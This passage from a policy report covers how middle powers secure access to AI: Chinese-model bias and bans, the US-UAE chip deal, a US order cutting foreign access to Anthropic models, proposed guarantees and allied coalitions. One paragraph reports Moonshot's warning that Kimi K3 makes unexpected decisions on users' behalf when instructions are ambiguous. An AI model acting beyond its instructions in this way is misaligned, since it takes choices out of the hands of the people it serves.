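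Bias is better documented, mostly for DeepSeek. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The security company CrowdStrike reported the same year that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws 19% of the time, but 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an accidental effect of political training. Whatever the cause, this is a good reason for a government to test a Chinese model on its country's sensitive subjects before using the model in schools or for official advice.

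Moonshot has also warned about a more ordinary fault in K3, "excessive proactiveness" (quoted in Woodward and Rogoyski). When instructions are ambiguous, K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. A benefits office using K3 would have to set firm limits on what the model can do.

### Which governments use or ban Chinese models

Most of the known bans apply to DeepSeek's app and online service rather than to published weights. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service in January 2025, and Australia removed it from government devices the next month. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. The Czech cyber agency's warning that July explicitly exempted open DeepSeek models that run locally and never contact the company's servers.

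India also treated the service and the weights differently. In early 2025 its finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, while the technology minister said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers.

Worldwide download figures are weak evidence of government use. Xinhua reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in a year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion. Both outlets are Chinese state media, and download counts can overstate use because one developer's automated system can download the same small model thousands of times.

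Public programmes that adapt Chinese models are better evidence. The Tokyo company ABEJA built a Japanese-language model on Alibaba's Qwen with support from a government programme. Singapore's national AI programme adapted Qwen for Southeast Asian languages and released Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 in late 2025. People's Daily says Qwen's support for 119 languages helped.

Singapore built earlier versions of SEA-LION on models from Meta and Google. Its researchers own the regional data and the tests, so they can switch to another base model if Alibaba stops publishing Qwen or a better model appears. They would have to repeat the training, but that costs far less than building a frontier model.

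## The UAE agreement and other bargains for assured access

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has tried to secure its supply of AI by making itself useful to the United States. In May 2025 it promised to pay for American data centres, guard American technology and cut its AI ties with China, and in return the US government agreed to let it buy advanced chips. By December 2026 the UAE had received some of the chips and finished the first two buildings of a huge data-centre campus. But the published terms include no promise of access to American models, and Emirati users lost Fable 5 in June 2026, as French and Japanese users did.

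### What each side promised

The US Department of Commerce's official summary of the deal, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only four paragraphs long. More detail comes from a White House statement and Reuters' unnamed sources, both cited in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, and from a later Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

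| Who | Promise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Support a one-gigawatt data centre, the first part of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | Official summary |
| United States | Allow chip imports, possibly 500,000 of Nvidia's best a year | Unnamed sources |
| UAE | Build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own | White House |
| UAE | Align its security rules with American ones and stop anyone diverting chips | White House |
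| UAE | Cut AI ties with China | Reuters |

Few countries could afford the third of these promises. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the full campus would cost about $190 billion, and matching it in the United States would cost the same amount again, though American partners will pay for part of it. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion to its wider partnership with the United States, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

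Although the campus is in the UAE and is being built by G42, an AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, American companies will also operate its data centres. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing power is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers, which can serve customers up to 3,200 kilometres away. G42 is also testing a system that shows American partners, in real time, who is using American chips in the UAE. Such surveillance, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, usually comes from controlling a network's hub, but here the customer is building it.

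### What the UAE had by December 2026

Washington authorised chip exports in November 2025 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*), and the first batch had arrived by May 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Engineers were still commissioning them (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). This capacity had been due in the third quarter (UAE Preferred, *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*).

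Two hundred megawatts is only 4% of the planned campus, but it is twenty times the power of the cluster that trained Mistral's Large 4. The UAE has therefore gained a lot of nearby hardware very quickly.

The rest of the campus may look quite different from the original plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces named the new campus, which stands near an air base that hosts American troops, as a possible target. Reuters' sources expect the UAE to spread later phases over several sites, put some of them underground and add air defences, although G42 says work is going as planned. A country that only buys API access from the United States doesn't take on this risk of attack.

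The UAE's clearest legal gain came in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a Commerce Department rule that lets three groups receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42, until 6 April 2027.
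- Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. The UAE's national AI champion must either become American in some sense or ask Washington for permission again after nine months. The American companies have no such deadline. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to become the template for other partners.

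### How the UAE fared in June

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) uses the UAE as its example of successful alignment with a superpower. It credits Abu Dhabi with negotiating access to advanced models and calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

Four months later, the order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, with no exception for the UAE, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reports that developers in Dubai and Abu Dhabi lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

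A finished campus would not have helped, because the order depended on the user's nationality, not the servers' location. An Emirati engineer using a server in Abu Dhabi would still have counted as a foreigner under the order.

The July rule didn't fix this either. It exempts approved organisations from certain chip licences, but approval does not override part 744 of the export regulations, which includes section 744.22(b), one of the two provisions Lutnick cited in June. Commerce could therefore let an Emirati ministry import chips without those licences and still order an American company to stop serving it.

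The UAE does have computing power that would be hard to take back. A ministry with its own chips could run an open-weight model during any cut-off. A Chinese model such as Kimi K3 might be awkward after the promise to cut AI ties with China, but the UAE could use Large 4 or its own Falcon models.

### Importing on negotiated terms

Most middle powers can't pay what the UAE is paying. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* proposes a cheaper bargain, in which governments sign long-term framework agreements with American developers. The agreements would cover each government's own use and set minimum terms for private customers.

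Leicht argues that when a country has weaker AI, its companies face competitors with better tools, its officials have to process large numbers of AI-written applications and legal challenges, and its defenders face attackers who have nearly the best models. A national champion that lags behind the frontier can make this worse, because ministers who have invested in one tend to make public bodies use it or wait another year for it to catch up.

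He distinguishes three risks for an importer, each with its own remedy.

| Risk | How it could happen | Leicht's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or worse service | A provider exploits customers who can't easily leave | Data centres and software that work with several models |
| Rationing | A provider needs its chips for training or for American customers | Suppliers in many countries, and more computing power at home |
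| Cut-off | A government orders the provider to stop | Secure domestic machines for national security, and a weaker allied model as a fallback |

The first two remedies are sound and don't need Washington's consent. The third is only partial, as Leicht admits. He called a complete cut-off a "nuclear option" that would damage the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order was much narrower, but it suggests that a short cut-off does the exporter less harm. Anthropic kept expanding quickly afterwards, and no large group of foreign customers is known to have left.

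Existing agreements fall well short of Leicht's proposal. He thinks the closest is probably the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Britain and the United States signed in 2025, but it has stalled. The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, supports "full-stack" packages that combine chips, cloud services, models and applications. These packages would suit a country with little infrastructure of its own. But Morgan Lewis notes that they must comply with export controls, so a buyer would depend on Washington at every layer and be no safer from a repeat of what happened in June.

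The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* also proposes that Australia accept dependence and try to improve its terms. Chatham House calls its version "informed dependence" and recommends bilateral agreements that state what access a country gets and when the other side may suspend it. The published terms of the UAE deal state neither.

### What an enforceable guarantee would contain

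Suppose Britain persuaded the United States to put such terms in writing. A useful guarantee would have four parts (the time limits here are only examples):

1. **Published grounds.** Washington could restrict a model only for listed reasons, such as evidence that it enables serious attacks, and would have to show that evidence to the British government. In June it gave even Anthropic the evidence only verbally.
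2. **Notice.** Users would get 30 days to move to another model. In an emergency Washington could act at once, but the suspension would end after a week unless it renewed it with reasons. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes.
3. **Exemptions.** Named hospitals, power companies and cyber defenders would keep their access during a suspension. Commerce did much the same for more than 100 American institutions on 26 June.
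4. **Remedies.** Customers would get refunds and help with switching, and essential services could keep running a copy of the model on secure machines in Britain.

Commerce already writes rules of this kind for chips. Under the July rule, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide whether to approve a company in the UAE, and the department must tell the company within five days of the decision. The department could publish a similar list of approved foreign users for models, but the list would also have to protect those users from orders under part 744.

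The harder problem is enforcing the guarantee if the US government says national security requires breaking it. A British hospital could sue its provider, but the provider would answer that the US government had made the service illegal. American courts can do little, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A customer can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers, as Legion did in June, but that case ended without a ruling.

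International law gives even weaker assurance. World Trade Organization rules have an exception for essential security interests, and the United States maintains that each country decides for itself when the exception applies. The organisation's appeals body has not functioned since 2019, so a country that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing. A president can also drop an agreement signed by a predecessor. An act of Congress would last longer and bind the Commerce Department, but Congress could repeal it.

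The best remedies are therefore those that don't need a judge, such as holding back something the United States wants. The UAE could slow its spending on American data centres, although whatever it has already built there is under American jurisdiction. Forethought suggests that allies help the United States compete with China in return for continued access. It treats finding such a remedy as the difficult part of its plan, and asks what Britain could realistically do if Washington refused access.

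The other is the copy in Britain. If the machines had no outside connection, like Google's cloud for the Ministry of Defence, nobody in Washington could switch the model off. But developers would worry about theft, the US government would have to allow the weights to leave the country, and the copy would become outdated. For a hospital or a power company, a year-old model that is certain to work would still be valuable.

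A written guarantee without such a copy would also have some value, because it would force officials to give reasons and warn allies, and make them less likely to cut off a hospital by accident. But it would not justify getting rid of the fallback.

### Galileo: building despite assurances

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. When the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, it said it did not intend to start again. European governments approved Galileo, their own system, less than two years later, despite objections from the Pentagon. They saw the American assurance as a policy that a later president could reverse.

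The dispute ended fairly well. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals compatible, and in 2007 Washington announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. Most new phones now use both systems. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, they relied on GPS. Europe therefore built an alternative without losing access to the American system, and each system became a backup for the other.

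Galileo's timeline is less encouraging. The system began its first services in December 2016, more than fourteen years after governments approved it. Europe could tolerate the delay because GPS kept working, but an AI programme that slow would be far out of date by the time it launched.

Britain's experience also shows that partners in a joint system can shut each other out. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion to Galileo, but after it voted to leave the European Union, the EU barred it from security work on Galileo's encrypted service for governments. Britain gave up on that service in 2018. Any shared European model would need rules for members that leave.

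### Coalitions of middle powers

The best-known call for cooperation among middle powers came from Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, at Davos in January 2026. He said the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition" (Dubach, *The Rise of Middle Power Realism*, 2026). Carney wants "different coalitions for different issues" (Taipei Times, 2026), so the countries that cooperate on AI need not be the ones that cooperate on defence.

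Canada has gone furthest in defence, where it has joined the EU's €150 billion procurement programme. Its cooperation with Germany on AI is based on declarations of intent, which don't oblige either country to share computing power or give the other access to a model.

Solidarity among allies is a weak point. The Taipei Times notes that most American allies stayed silent when the United States imposed 50% tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president. If an order like the one in June hit only one country, the others might well keep quiet to protect their own access.

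A more detailed plan from Brookings calls for Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their efforts in regulated industries such as hospitals, power grids, railways and telecoms. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so middle powers are unlikely to win on price. But a hospital regulator or a railway's insurer may refuse Chinese control systems however cheap they are, which leaves room for a more expensive supplier from a trusted country.

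The central idea is that members would make binding commitments to buy from one another. Japan might commit to buying a European hospital management system, for example, while European railways commit to buying Japanese inspection robots. Each supplier could then borrow against guaranteed sales and improve its product with data from real use. The members would also share large training runs and keep a joint stock of AI chips in case the United States cut off sales.

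According to Brookings, the plan needs several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national programmes, including the EU's gigafactories, can plausibly provide tens of billions. Joint EU borrowing could fill part of the gap, but it would face legal challenges and require changes to the EU budget that every member must approve.

Washington might also object. Japan, South Korea, the UAE and the EU have signed the declaration behind Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling signatories they could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a new AI organisation led by China, but the wording could also cover the Brookings coalition. Reuters could not find out whether the department would send the letter.

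In an interview with Reed, Leicht also supports a much larger joint effort, in which allied democracies would build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. This is hard to reconcile with *Import Imperatives*, where he calls the hope of building frontier models ill-fated, unless the difference is that countries would now share the cost. At $125 billion a year, the effort would take about 0.6% of the combined GDP of the G7 countries other than the United States. That is about three times what Anthropic now spends on compute, though Anthropic might soon catch up if it keeps growing at its recent rate.

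### Leicht and Caffarra on who would gain

Leicht has more recently proposed combining American models with European industry. American AI companies lack the data and expertise that European manufacturers have, and they also want sites for data centres. In his view, each side would need the other, so neither could easily exploit its partner. He wants governments to encourage joint ventures and relax the rules on industrial data.

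The economist Cristina Caffarra, who has long worked on competition cases, thinks this would make Europe more dependent. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) argues that the important question is who controls the system once the factory and the model are integrated. Europe already depends on American companies for cloud services, and she expects the same to happen on the factory floor. Her later article, *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), objects to the assumption that Europe should accept almost any terms to get frontier models. She wants Europe to build its own computing power and the layers above it.

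An invented example shows what they disagree about. A German machine maker pays €2 million a year for an American model that runs its production line. A competing provider offers an equally good model at the same price, but switching would cost €12 million because engineers would have to rebuild and retest the line. Over a three-year contract, the first provider could charge almost €4 million a year extra before switching became worthwhile. If the company had kept its data and control software in a form that other models could use, and switching cost only €3 million, the first provider could charge less than €1 million a year extra.

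Caffarra is right that owning good factories doesn't protect a manufacturer in the first situation, because its production line works with only one model while the AI company can sell to other factories. The UAE's agreement also supports her argument. The UAE put more money into it than any European country is likely to offer, and still accepted American operators, American monitoring and a deadline for its national champion to become American.

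But her alternative would take years, and Large 4 shows how far behind a European model can be in the meantime. A manufacturer that waits for a European system may lose customers to a Chinese or American competitor that didn't wait. The sensible course is to use American models now, as Leicht recommends, on the condition that the European company keeps its data and can switch models cheaply. Governments could attach that condition to any subsidy for a joint venture. The manufacturer would still need a fallback model in case a US order covered every American provider.

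### Which strategy fits which future

The value of a bargain for access depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. The table uses their names for these futures. The strategy for Chokepoint World is also theirs, while the strategies for the other three follow from the two variables.

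| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | *Adopt for Advantage*: use cheap models widely and well | *Tiered Access*: negotiate for the best models where they matter most |
| **Fast progress** | *Transform or Die*: reorganise companies and public services quickly | *Chokepoint World*: supply something the United States can't do without |

A guarantee of access would be of little use in the left-hand column, where anyone could download a nearly equal model. It would be most useful in Chokepoint World, but Washington would also have the strongest reasons to break it there, since the best models would have serious military uses. Negotiated access looks most dependable in Tiered Access, where the best models are valuable but progress is slower, so governments have time to agree on rules and less cause for alarm.

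Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note that the world could move from one box to another. In late 2026, different kinds of work already belong in different boxes. Routine office work sits on the left, and the search for unknown software flaws sits on the right. A government could therefore rely on open-weight models for most of its offices and save its bargaining power to secure frontier access for a few cyber defence teams.

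### What the bargains do about cyberattacks and jobs

Most of these arrangements are about getting AI, and few deal with the harm it does.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Help against cyberattacks | Help with lost jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UAE partnership | Agreed, partly delivered | Protects chips from diversion | Construction and data-centre work |
| Pax Silica | Signed declaration | Indirect, through safer supply chains | None |
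| American export packages | US government programme | Depends on the package | None |
| G7 "trusted partners" scheme | Leaders discussed it in June | Yes, its main purpose | None |
| Leicht's import agreements | Proposal | Better tools for defenders | Helps companies compete |
| Brookings' coalition | Proposal | More secure critical infrastructure | Some industrial jobs |

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defensive tools. But guaranteed access wouldn't cover a clinic's costs of installing patches or replacing an unsupported system.

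None of the proposals does much for people whose work AI replaces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* comes closest, since it proposes that middle powers compete at adapting AI to their own economies and governments. A good guarantee of access could even speed up job losses by reassuring employers who hesitate to replace staff with a service that a foreign government might withdraw.
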